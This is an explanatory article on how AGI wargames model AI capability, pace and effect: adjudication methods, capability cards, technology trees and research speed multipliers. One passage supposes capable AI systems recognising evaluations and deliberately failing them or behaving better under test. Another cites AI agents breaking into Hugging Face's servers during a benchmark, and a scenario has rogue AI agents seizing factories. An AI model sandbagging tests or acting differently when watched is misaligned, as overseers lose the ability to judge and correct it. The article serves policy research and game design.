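# How Designers and Umpires Decide What AI Can Do in AGI Wargames

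## What an AGI wargame asks its umpire to decide

In an artificial general intelligence (AGI) wargame, people play states or companies making decisions as AI approaches or passes human ability across most tasks. Universities, think tanks and forecasting groups have run such games since at least 2020, some to teach and some to rehearse a crisis that governments may face. The organisers have to supply everything in the game's world except the players' decisions, including an AI system more capable than any that anyone in the room has used.

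Midway through a game, the team playing the United States, which controls the leading AI, might submit a one-line order telling the AI to disable a Chinese rival's largest data centre. The umpire must then decide whether the data centre shuts down, for how long, and whether the Chinese team learns who did it. The other players will spend the next hour reacting to that decision as if it were a fact.

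### The basic terms

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as having players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences the players must respond to. A wargame need not involve a war. A tabletop exercise is usually simpler and consists of a discussion around a scenario. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) classes most tabletop exercises as qualitative games, in which players say in their own words what they would do and may do anything possible in real life.

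Play runs in turns. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes a cycle in which the player studies a situation and picks a course of action, and then someone evaluates how likely it is to succeed. Each turn represents a period of game time, which can range from minutes to years. An inject is a piece of news or intelligence that the organisers give players during the game, such as a report that a rival has stolen a copy of the leading AI.

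Adjudication is the procedure an umpire uses to decide the results of players' actions, and each decision is a ruling. Published games also call the umpire an adjudicator, facilitator, game master or white cell, but these names can refer to different jobs. In NATO's handbook, the facilitator keeps time and explains rules while a separate adjudicator decides results, though in a small game one person does both. "White" can also refer to players instead of the umpire. In the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), it is the colour for players who represent diplomats and humanitarian bodies.

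### Capability, pace and effect

The order against the data centre looks like one question, but the umpire has to fill in three unknowns to answer it.

The umpire has to decide the AI's capability, its pace of change and its effect. Capability is what the AI can do, such as whether it can find its own way into a guarded network, and whether it manages this every time or one time in five. Pace is how fast that capability changes. If a turn represents three months and the AI is helping to build its own successor, the system that receives an order in turn four may be much stronger than the one that received the same order in turn three. Effect is what using the AI achieves in the world. If the break-in works, the company attacked may lose a weekend or its place in the race, depending partly on whether it has backups and a second site. The umpire can't judge the effect from the AI's capability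 alone, because it depends on the victim's wiring, spare parts and politics.

Umpires can easily run the three together, but an invented example shows why they should keep them separate. One umpire gives the AI a 60 per cent chance of getting in, and gives a successful break-in a 50 per cent chance of stopping work for long enough to matter, so the attack has a 30 per cent chance of success (0.6 × 0.5). A colleague puts the chance of entry at 90 per cent but thinks only one break-in in three would stop work for that long, which also gives 30 per cent. The two umpires therefore use the same odds this turn. By next turn the AI has improved, and both put entry at 95 per cent. The first now gives the attack about a 48 per cent chance of success, and the second about 32. A player deciding whether to strike at once or wait would conclude from the first umpire's odds that waiting is worthwhile,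 and from the second's that it hardly matters.

### Why a tank battle is easier

Umpires of conventional battles face the same three unknowns but can look most of them up. The Canadian site OpAnalytics describes how combat simulations such as Janus track movement, line of sight and detections, and classify damage to a vehicle by whether it can still move or fire. Engineers can measure these effects on a test range, and historians can count them after a battle. Pace hardly matters, because a tank's range does not double within a few days.

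The Ministry of Defence gives an example of how useful such data can be. At ten in the morning on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, the designer of a commercial board game called *Gulf Strike*, for a wargame of the developing situation. He had a version running by three that afternoon because the units, the ground and the weapons already had numbers attached. Planners later played it with real information on the forces. In the game, the war took two turns and the American side lost almost nothing. The Army's own analysts disagreed with Herman about this result, but events largely bore it out.

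Even in military games, umpires can calculate only some of the outcomes. Slides published by Professional Wargaming (2025) separate fights, fires and battles from "unmeasurable" engagements, such as politics, morale, influence and cyber, where human nature or a lack of data matters more. Turnitsa's survey of adjudication methods concentrates on combat and leaves out political, economic and social effects. Turnitsa also concludes that interpreting what players are trying to achieve will still require human umpires.

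An AGI crisis consists largely of this unmeasurable material, and the AI at its centre has no track record. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) justifies its use of games on the grounds that AGI was still hypothetical and people did not agree on what the word meant. There is now some evidence from a real incident. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) works with an exercise about the events of July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a commercial platform. It is much weaker evidence about a guarded site whose owner expects an attack, and weaker still about the AI of two game years later. NATO's handbook warns against judging future digital combat with tables from industrial-age warfare, and an umpire who applies this year's cyber statistics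 to a much stronger AI makes the same mistake over a shorter interval.

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

Umpires disagreed about how far to trust tables long before computers existed. Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for a *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame"). The chief of the general staff introduced it to the army after a demonstration in 1824. In early games, tables and dice decided each clash, such as a cannon against a line of infantry. Epstein recounts that by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow for real operations. Both approaches have been used ever since.

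The Ministry of Defence's handbook names three main methods of adjudication, which differ in how much the umpire may decide. In rigid adjudication, rules and data fixed in advance determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpire decides the result using professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the result the rules give and may modify or overrule it. The handbook adds a consensual method, in which players and umpires decide the result by collective opinion.

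Each method would handle the attack on the data centre differently. Under a rulebook, a cyberattack on a defended site might succeed on a roll of 11 or more on a twenty-sided die, which is a 50 per cent chance. A rigid umpire rolls and applies the result. A semi-rigid umpire might raise the target to 15 because the Chinese team disconnected part of the site last turn, which lowers the chance to 30 per cent, and would explain the change. In free adjudication, no rule sets the target. The umpire may simply declare that the attack fails, or may choose a target and roll, so a game that uses dice does not necessarily have rules that set the odds.

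The Ministry of Defence suggests rigid methods for clear problems such as physical combat, and free or consensual ones for "soft" problems. That advice favours free adjudication for AGI games, as does the shortage of data. Professional Wargaming notes in another set of slides that rigid games need more data and a designer confident in the subject, while free-play games need less if the right players and experts are present. Still, even when knowledge of the subject is poor, everybody can see a rigid rule and dispute it before play. A free ruling depends on one person's understanding of AI, which is why the wargame theorist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the umpire the dominant player.

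### Exercises in which nobody rules

Some exercises have no rulings. The organisers write the events beforehand and the players discuss what they would do, but their decisions don't change what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls exercises without adjudication "decision games" and recommends them because designers can build them quickly. Games called "seminar" games differ on this point. NATO's has no formal adjudication, but in the Ministry of Defence's, players face the consequences of their decisions. The ministry's handbook distinguishes its seminar game from a structured discussion, where decisions have no consequences.

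The writers of a scripted game still have to settle the three unknowns, but they do so weeks before the players arrive. Smith and colleagues report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One game week later, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. These details fix what the agents can do, how quickly the crisis moves and how much damage results. Participants may find all of it implausible, but there is no umpire's ruling for them to dispute.

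### What the game is for

How much freedom an umpire should have depends on what the organisers want from the game. In 2020, the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels sorted policy games into four purposes. Hogan and Brennen arrange these by whether the research aims to understand a problem or address it, and by whether it is at an early or a mature stage. Bartels's purposes describe the game, and what each demands of the umpire follows fairly directly.

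A game that explores a system draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. The umpire should treat assumptions as provisional and let players challenge them. If an engineer objects that no AI could get into a data centre without an insider's help, that objection is one of the game's findings. If the umpire used a fixed table to override it, the experts would learn only the designer's opinion.

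An umpire needs nearly the opposite temperament when the organisers want to compare conditions. The organisers change one thing, say the length of the American lead, and look for differences in what people do. The same order must therefore have the same odds of success in every run unless the changed condition affects it. Hogan and Brennen made this kind of comparison with a program in which language models play every part, so runs are easy to repeat. They gave the leaders of two fictional countries either peaceful or warlike instructions, kept the crisis the same and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict followed in one run with two peaceful leaders, four with one of each, and 14 with two warlike leaders. They caution against trusting the raw frequencies. Human games rarely get 20 runs per condition, so an umpire who is more generous in one run than in another can produce a difference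 as large as the one the organisers were looking for.

If a game meant to find new options goes well, players will give orders that the rules don't cover. For example, the American team might invite Chinese inspectors into its own data centre and leave the rival's alone. The umpire has to work out how this would happen and decide its consequences, rather than reject it because no rule applies. That requires something close to free adjudication, and knowledge of more fields than one person usually has.

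In an evaluation game, the umpire judges what participants did against a standard, which needs to be in writing before play. The umpire also has to separate the quality of a decision from the luck in its outcome. An order with a 70 per cent chance of success fails three times in ten on average, so a team whose order failed may still have chosen well.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues add teaching to these purposes. A teacher may want a particular lesson to come up, and the Ministry of Defence allows the umpire to steer results towards training objectives. But it warns that steering towards average results can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. This matters for a class on AI policy, because the unlikely outcome may be the one worth teaching. Steering also spoils the game as evidence, because a researcher can learn nothing from the data centre's survival if the umpire saved it to keep the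 lesson on course.

### Three recurring exercises

Three exercises supply much of the published experience with AGI games, and they leave very different amounts to the umpire.

Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, some playing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and others playing technology companies. A game usually takes four to twelve players and about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge; Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) gives four to five hours. Teams choose their actions secretly and at the same time. A technology tree, a chart of which AI advances must come before others, limits what they can develop, and the facilitator decides much of the rest by judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played from September 2020 to July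 2024.

Robot Insurgency is one of the Day After AGI games run by RAND, an American research organisation. Each game lasts two hours, with 10 to 16 participants and two scripted turns set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the Robot Insurgency runs, the participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor who had called the meeting. An expert briefs the group at the start of each turn and answers questions, and notetakers record the discussion. The second turn is written before the first begins, so the format does not meet NATO's definition of a wargame. This matters little for RAND's purpose, which is to list the issues, capabilities and plans that officials turn to in a crisis. The format also requires no preparation from participants and is easy to repeat. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in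 one year, and according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* the total has reached the hundreds.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its tabletop exercise on its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the whole field of AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The scenario fixed the pace at which AI improved, and a dice roll decided the AI's values. Adler played the AI and admitted that a real superintelligence would have made better plans. Other groups have adapted the format, including Sentient Futures, which works on animal welfare and ran a four-round, three-hour version about the animal movement.

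## Describing the AI's capabilities and what each player knows of them

All three exercises need a description of the AI before anyone can give it an order. RAND wrote the description into its scenario, the AI Futures Project took it from *AI 2027*, and Intelligence Rising prints much of it on cards. An umpire who rules on free-form orders also needs a private statement, written before play, of what each side's AI can really do. Without one, the umpire makes up the AI's abilities order by order, and the team that argues best may end up with the strongest AI.

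### Labels, levels and profiles

The shortest way to describe the AI's capabilities is with a label, such as "the American company has AGI". Designers use the word for different things, though everyone in the room thinks they understand it. In Intelligence Rising, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, AGI means an agent that pursues goals, and a separate entry covers Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of specialised systems that together do a similar range of work. In one of RAND's scenarios, AGI is a performance threshold that a company claims to have crossed. The label also doesn't specify whether the AI can break into networks, so a player who pictures a tireless office worker and a player who pictures a machine that no defence can stop will both object to the ruling on the Chinese data centre, for opposite reasons.

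A ladder of levels gives more detail. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known one in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately, and treat how much autonomy people give a system as a further question. An umpire can use this ladder to write that the American AI is expert and the Chinese one competent, so players can see who is ahead.

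The umpire can't turn a capability level into odds of success, because a percentile only ranks the AI among people, and success also depends on how hard the task is. A locksmith at the 90th percentile may be able to open nearly every front door in a town but no bank vault. Giving the whole system one level also hides differences between its skills. An AI may write code better than almost any programmer but be mediocre at predicting how Beijing will respond to an ultimatum.

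A profile lists tasks and gives a success rate for each under stated conditions. This is an invented extract from an umpire's private profile of the American AI:

| Task, in one game month | True success rate | American team's belief | Chinese team's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw in one widely used program | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| Enter a guarded network through a flaw already found | 30% | 30% | 30% |
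| Do a research engineer's work without help | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Predict a foreign government's answer to an ultimatum | 35% | 70% | 35% |

The umpire can base rulings on this profile. It also shows that the American team overrates its AI most at predicting what foreign governments will do, perhaps because the AI's political forecasts are fluent.

Profiles leave out any task the designer didn't think of, and a figure like 40 per cent looks as if somebody measured it. The rates are also easy to multiply carelessly. A 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw and a 30 per cent chance of getting in through it make a 12 per cent chance overall only if the target runs the program in which the AI found the flaw. Profiles are also long, since covering twenty tasks for four teams' systems over six turns takes 480 success rates. A sensible compromise is to profile the half-dozen tasks that players are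 likely to order and give a level for everything else.

### Technology trees

Unlike a profile, which describes an AI at one moment, a technology tree shows what the AI can become. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) includes the tree that Intelligence Rising used when it first adopted fixed rules in 2019. Each technology on the tree unlocks products and capabilities, and each of these has a card listing the technology it requires and its effect on the game's numbers. Teams divide a limited stock of "talent", meaning AI researchers, between research and products, and they roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. Deciding how fast teams should advance along the tree requires separate assumptions.

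For the two years before that, the game had no tree. Players did what they liked, and the results depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". The tree set out part of that model in writing.

The 2019 version had too many branches for some players. As capabilities multiplied, they chose research projects at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or focused only on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues suspect that this was partly realistic, since real decision-makers may be just as lost if AI speeds up its own development. But a designer who wants to study how players make choices learns little when they choose at random.

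The tree in the later online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. It has four levels, and basic research at the fourth leads to either AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. Capabilities include automated vulnerability discovery and an autonomous cyber weapon. Players can understand the tree quickly, but every team has to follow the same routes. Two companies that have reached the same level in both lanes look identical on the tree, even if one's system fails twice as often.

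*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for the game's players, shows three cards from the first level of the language lane. General Language Model, a research paper, adds one point of talent. Prompt Continuation, a product, adds one point of budget. Automated Propaganda, a capability, adds one point of soft power, which teams use to shape opinion and legislation.

Under the same briefing, a team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, so a team that started level and gained three points of soft power would win unless somebody responded. The single point for automated propaganda is therefore a third of the lead needed to win. The card doesn't explain why the propaganda is worth that much, which leaves a player who doubts the value with no reasoning to dispute. It also gives the propaganda no chance of failing. The points suit a four-hour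 teaching game in which nobody has time for more, but an umpire who must decide whether a particular data centre shuts down needs a fuller card.

### NATO's cards for future weapons

Well before AGI games began, military planners had to describe machines that did not yet exist. NATO does this with the Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, which uses cards called "Ideas of Systems". Each card describes a working future system and what it would do for its owner, which is more useful to a player than the name of a technology. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* announced a four-day session in which technicians, analysts and officers from eight countries would play four scenarios to assess such systems.

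Players first play without the cards. *Disruptive Technology Assessment Game* (Bogner, 2010) describes a Canadian session that followed NATO's order of play. Eight officers and two scientific advisers split into a red and a blue team, and each team wrote a plan and confronted the other using existing means. The organisers then handed out the cards, and both teams revised their plans and met again. The four cards used came from a set of candidates that scientists and engineers had written under time pressure a week earlier. Officers had challenged the candidates, and judges had looked for the ones the red team would need the most responses to counter.

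The reason for playing twice is to measure the card. Gitanjali Adlakha-Hutcheon, who organised the Canadian game, went on to develop the method under the name Methodology for Assessing Disruptions, or MAD. Adlakha-Hutcheon, in *MAD Beyond Defence*, writes the measure as a subtraction:

Potential for causing disruption = plan with card − plan without card

The minus sign means that analysts compare the two plans and list what changed. A card that changes nothing isn't disruptive, however capable the machine it describes. The comparison is flawed because teams in MAD also learn their opponent's plan before they revise their own, so some of the change may come from that knowledge. A designer who borrows the method for an AGI game could have teams revise twice, once after seeing the opponent's plan and again after receiving the card.

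*2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part I Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of how people make such cards. Over two days in Ottawa, 24 participants produced 47 cards, most of them about a page long. Two teams of scientists, each with a military adviser, wrote 18 for problems set in the Horn of Africa in the 2020s. A red team of officers, playing insurgents and pirates, wrote 13 and attacked the scientists' cards in front of referees. Individuals wrote the other 16 afterwards, and nobody attacked those.

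AGI games have an obvious successor to one of the scientists' cards, which described a military network with an AI immune system that would trace and disable any machine trying to break in. The red team answered that it would make the attack appear to come from someone else's computer, and might even trick the network into attacking its own side. The scientists conceded that their system could damage machines whose owners didn't know hackers were using them. An inventor working alone can easily miss a weakness like that, so someone thinking as an opponent should help write the countermeasures on a card.

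The red team didn't always attack the card itself. When the scientists presented sensors to protect a new road, it planned to wreck the local banks so that nobody could pay the builders. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues recommend that in future the red team should concentrate on attacking the card, and that both teams should then repair it together. That would produce better cards. But players in an AGI game will also make indirect attacks like the one on the banks, and an umpire whose cards cover only direct attacks will have nothing prepared for them.

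They also noticed that the two teams of scientists had produced very similar cards. They offer several explanations, including the balanced mix of specialists on the teams and a reading package that pointed everyone to the same seven technologies. The same thing can happen when people design AGI wargames. If everyone who helps write the cards has just read *AI 2027*, their agreement is weak evidence that the cards are right.

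### A card for finding software flaws

Automated vulnerability discovery is one of the capabilities on Intelligence Rising's tree. It means using AI to find software flaws that let an outsider do things the software's owner never intended. The card below describes it for an invented game set in 2028. Its numbers illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

| Line | Entry on the umpire's copy |
|---|---|
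| Task | Given a copy of one program, find an unknown flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a machine using it, and demonstrate the flaw on a test machine. Entering a real network is a separate task. |
| Reliability | 40% for the first month's search of a program; 10% for each further month on the same program. |
| Compute needed | 5% of the owner's computing capacity for each program searched. |
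| Prerequisites | Level 3 in the language lane; a copy of the program. |
| Effect | One usable flaw, which permits attempts to enter any site that runs the program. |
| Countermeasure | Each month there is a 25% chance that somebody else finds the flaw and the maker repairs it. A site that has disconnected the program is safe. |
| Visibility to rivals | None during the search. If the owner uses the flaw, there is a 50% chance that the victim finds out how the attacker got in. |
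| Evidence | In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into Hugging Face's servers. The success rates are the designer's estimates. |

The most important line on the card is the one that states the AI's task. Players tend to assume that an AI that can find flaws in a system can also break into it, and an umpire who accepts this allows a much stronger AI than the card describes. The ruling on effects covers what an intruder can do once inside.

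Reliability needs two figures, one for the first attempt and a lower one for later attempts, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. If each monthly search had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance of finding it within three months would be 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). But an AI that has missed a flaw once will probably miss it again for the same reason. If the chance drops to 10 per cent after the first month, the three-month chance is only 51 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). If there is only one percentage, a determined team will keep repeating the order until it works.

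Under the compute line, searching eight programs at once takes 40 per cent of the company's computing capacity, which is then not available for building the next AI. Under the countermeasure line, each flaw has a 25 per cent chance of being repaired each month, so it has a 42 per cent chance of still working after three months. This puts some pressure on an American team with a stockpile of flaws to use them soon. The designer creates that pressure by setting the repair rate, and should be able to defend the figure.

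Designers are most likely to skip the evidence line. For this card, Epstein's exercise on the Hugging Face incident supplies a real event from 2026, which justifies including the capability but not the 40 per cent figure. A successful break-in doesn't show how many attempts failed, and the agents attacked a live service, whereas the card is about finding a flaw in a program on the owner's own machines. A better entry would be an evaluation that gave an AI a fixed set of programs with known flaws and reported how many it found, at what cost and with how much human help. The designer should date the entry and check it again before each run. Adlakha-Hutcheon usually sets games 10 to 15 years ahead but notes that for cyber concepts even three years counts as the far future.

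Players should get a shorter copy of each card. The team that owns the capability needs to know the task, the compute, the prerequisites, the effect, and how reliable its own engineers believe the capability is. Participants in Ottawa proposed something similar when they asked the organisers to remove the moves and countermoves from the front of each card before other players used it. Leaving them on would give every team a list of its rival's best replies at the start of the game.

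### True capability and believed capability

For each capability, the umpire tracks what the AI can do, what its owner believes it can do and what the rival believes. The umpire bases rulings on the true capability, while players act on their beliefs. In the profile above, the American company puts its AI's chance of finding a flaw at 55 per cent because engineers tested it on older programs, whose flaws it may have read about in training. The Chinese team puts the chance at 20 per cent, based on published papers that leave out the newest model. Both estimates are wrong, and the umpire can explain why after the game.

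An umpire can accidentally reveal how capable the AI really is. If the American team orders a search and the umpire asks it to roll 13 or more on a twenty-sided die, the team learns that the real chance of success is 40 per cent. The umpire should roll out of sight and report only whether the AI found anything. The team learns very little from a failure, since it already expected the search to fail 45 per cent of the time.

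Teams in Intelligence Rising may research in secret, and the facilitator resolves that work privately, so rivals learn only what the team publishes or what their own spies discover. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that the theft of AI models or of the methods behind them was among the most common events across all the games. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. A team knows more about its own products, because the card for a finished product lists its effect, but a team that builds AGI does not know whether it is safe until somebody rolls for it. Avin and colleagues describe an early game without fixed rules that ended in 2035, with sources confirming to the *New York Times* that AGI existed and putting the chance that it was safe anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent.

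Doubt about capability is the main problem in Two Moonshots, another of RAND's Day After AGI games. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support, saying that its system has crossed a threshold that represents AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of the game in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*.

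Participants found they had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could recommend much. An American company that wanted help made one claim explicitly. The other was implied by the Chinese government's plan to reach AGI in a year, since the government must have thought this was possible, though it might have been mistaken. Participants wanted the US government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to work out whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who expected the first to reach AGI to gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive measures and were ready to bypass normal government procedure to carry them out.

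In a game with rulings, the umpire would have to know whether the company is right, and could let the government team test the system. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the claim is true. An AI that has the capability passes the test 90 per cent of the time, and one that lacks it passes 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because some answers leaked into its training data. Bayes' rule, the right way to revise a belief on new evidence, is easiest to follow by imagining 100 such companies. Of the 30 that have the capability, 27 pass, and of the 70 that lack it, 14 pass. So 27 of the 41 that pass have the capability, and a pass should raise the team's belief from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent. A failure should lower it to about 5 per cent, because 3 of the 59 that fail have the capability.

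To run this at the table, the umpire checks the truth in the private statement and rolls a twenty-sided die out of sight. The system passes on 18 or lower if the company is right, and on 4 or lower if it is wrong. The team receives the result and a note on how often the test errs, and draws its own conclusion. It may well ask for a second test. If the errors are independent, a second pass raises the probability that the company is right to 90 per cent. If the same leaked answers would produce the same false pass, the second test adds no information. The umpire needs to decide which case applies before the team asks.

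The AI may also interfere with the test. Recent models often suspect that they are being evaluated, and a capable one might then hide its ability. Suppose half of the capable systems that would have passed now fail on purpose. The pass rate for capable systems drops from 90 to 45 per cent, and the chance that a system that passes has the capability is only 49 per cent. The change after a failure matters more, because the chance that the system has the capability is now about 23 per cent instead of 5. A government that relaxes after a failed test is therefore taking a much larger risk than it thinks. Suspicion can also lead an AI to behave better in a test than outside it, so a clean safety result is also weaker evidence than it appears.

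### Printed cards or open description

Intelligence Rising has used both open description and fixed options. CSER reports that writing down the players' powers, their research options and how actions resolve made the experience more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part fully and reduced the expertise the facilitator needed. These changes matter even more to a researcher who wants to compare runs.

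The drawback of the cards is that players start to pick their actions from them. Lefferts and van der Hulst, in *Future Game Concept Exploration*, warn of a "gamer mode" in which players optimise for winning and stop treating the situation as real. A card worth one point of soft power encourages this. Avin and colleagues did see a few players innovate "around" the research system by proposing new products and founding new organisations. But others will assume that anything without a card is forbidden, and an umpire who wants to know what governments might do with such an AI will then mostly learn which uses the designer thought of.

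Leaving everything open doesn't guarantee better ideas. Lefferts and van der Hulst designed a game for the Dutch Ministry of Defence in which players invent future systems. In earlier sessions, players had struggled to abandon their present way of thinking, and a panel meant to challenge their solutions couldn't react fast enough. The new game therefore gives players 14 technology cards, which they may combine into inventions or ignore. It also replaces the panel with a game master, who has two prepared challenges for each problem and picks the one that fits. The game master prices each invention at one to three of a team's ten coins, depending on its scope.

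An AGI game can borrow most of this. The designer prints cards for the orders players are likely to give and adds a stack of blank ones with the same eight lines. Suppose no card covers the American team's question, which is whether its AI can tell if a Chinese data centre is doing a large training run from the centre's electricity use. The team fills in the task and the prerequisites, which include a source of electricity readings. The umpire adds a reliability of, say, 70 per cent, the compute required, and a countermeasure. The countermeasure, which the American team doesn't see, is that the Chinese side can run generators on the site. The card then joins the printed set, so a team with the same idea in the next run of the game gets the same odds.

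## Setting how fast AI capabilities grow

A capability card is accurate for only one moment in the game. If the American AI finds a software flaw 40 per cent of the time in turn two, the umpire also needs a figure for turn three, based on more than a feeling that AI advances quickly. The designer provides that basis by setting rules for how the game's clock works, especially what can speed up or slow down AI research.

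### Four ways to run the clock

The simplest method is a fixed timetable. The designer decides in advance what the leading AI can do in each turn, and the players can't change it. Smith and colleagues used one for Robot Insurgency, and so did the organisers of the session that Adler joined. A fixed timetable makes runs easy to compare and leaves the umpire nothing to calculate. But it is realistic only if no player could affect the pace of research. If a player acting as president closes a third of the country's data centres, they will expect AI progress to slow, and the umpire must either abandon the timetable or explain why the closures had no effect.

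Players have the most control over AI progress when the resources they commit to research change the timetable. Suppose the next level of AI requires 24 units of research talent. A company that commits 8 units a turn gets there in three turns. It needs only two turns if it hires enough people to commit 12 units, and six if it moves half of its original 8 to safety work. Intelligence Rising works roughly like this. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, its teams competed for researchers, chips and data, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it. Extra researchers often pursue the same ideas, so progress probably rises less than in proportion to effort. The method usually assumes proportional progress, but a designer may want each additional unit to count for less.

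Dice suit a designer who thinks breakthroughs are largely luck. If the chance is 25 per cent each turn, the chance of a breakthrough by the end of turn four is 68 per cent (1 − 0.75⁴). A constant chance means that earlier work doesn't help, because a team that has failed for three turns is no closer than when it began. The designer can fix this by starting at 10 per cent and adding 10 points a turn. The chance of a breakthrough by the end of turn four is then about the same, at 70 per cent, but it rarely comes before anyone has done much work. Players can spend resources on extra rolls if the rules allow it, but they can't plan around a fixed date for the breakthrough.

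Under a feedback rule, better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Intelligence Rising has a small version of this rule, in which the General Language Model card gives a team another point of talent to use for research. In a stronger version, AI does most of the research, and a team that is ahead pulls further ahead without using more resources. Players then have the most influence early on, often before they realise how much is at stake. To apply such a rule, the umpire needs a number for how much AI speeds up research.

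### The research speed multiplier

The research speed multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would without. In *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 5 means that one week of work with AI equals five weeks without it. The paper counts only progress in software, meaning better algorithms and data, and assumes that computing capacity hardly grows.

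Suppose the American leader has a multiplier of 10, the Chinese follower has a multiplier of 3, and both start a three-month turn with equally capable AI. The leader gains 30 months of ordinary progress, which is what its researchers would have achieved in 30 months without AI. The follower gains 9 months, so it ends the turn 21 months behind. For comparison, about 30 months separate the AI of June 2024 from that of December 2026, though more chips also contributed to that change.

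The result depends on other assumptions as well as the multipliers. Each row below the first changes one assumption, and all figures are months of ordinary progress after one three-month turn.

| Assumption | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up all research | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| The follower recovers half the gap by copying | 30 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| The follower steals the leader's AI at the end of the turn | 30 | 30 | 0 |
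| A fifth of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten | 10.7 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Half of ordinary progress comes from extra chips | 16.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Copying here means reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and studying its products. It makes a much bigger difference over a year than over one turn. Without copying, the gap after four turns, or one year, is 84 months. If the follower closes half the gap every turn, the gap is about 20 months after a year and never exceeds 21.

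Theft closes the gap at once, but the follower may fall behind again. If it has too few chips to run many copies of the stolen AI, its multiplier might be only 6, and it would be 12 months behind again by the end of the next turn. The umpire rules separately on whether the theft succeeds.

The row on experiments applies if the designer's 10 and 3 describe only the researchers' own work, such as thinking and coding. An ordinary month of research then contains 0.2 months of waiting for experiments and 0.8 months of the researchers' own work. The leader does that work ten times faster, in 0.08 months, so it makes an ordinary month's progress in 0.28 months and 10.7 months' progress in three. The limit cuts the leader's progress by nearly two-thirds and the follower's by less than a third, so a designer who believes that computing capacity is the bottleneck should expect closer races. The last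 row applies the multipliers to software alone, since AI can't build chip factories within a turn.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use similar reasoning to show why faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. They suppose that a superhuman coder, an AI that does the best engineer's coding faster and cheaply, makes coding about 100 times faster. They put the multiplier for research as a whole at only about 5, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. If coding took up 80 per cent of the process, even instant coding would make research only five times faster. A designer who used the coding figure of 100 as the research multiplier would therefore overstate how much research speeds up.

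The umpire also has to translate months of progress back into abilities. The easiest way is to write profiles of the AI in advance for several points, say 0, 12, 30 and 60 months of ordinary progress, and use the nearest profile. In the basic example, after one turn the leader moves to the 30-month profile and the follower to the 12-month one.

### Letting the multiplier rise

A feedback rule needs a multiplier that grows as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate it at four milestones: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best human AI researcher but is faster and cheap to copy, 250 for one vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence. They also estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help. They give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder can already do a researcher's job.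 If it can't, their median for the step from coder to researcher is about four years. They estimate 19 and 95 years for the next two steps. These figures are largely intuition, and the 80 per cent range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million.
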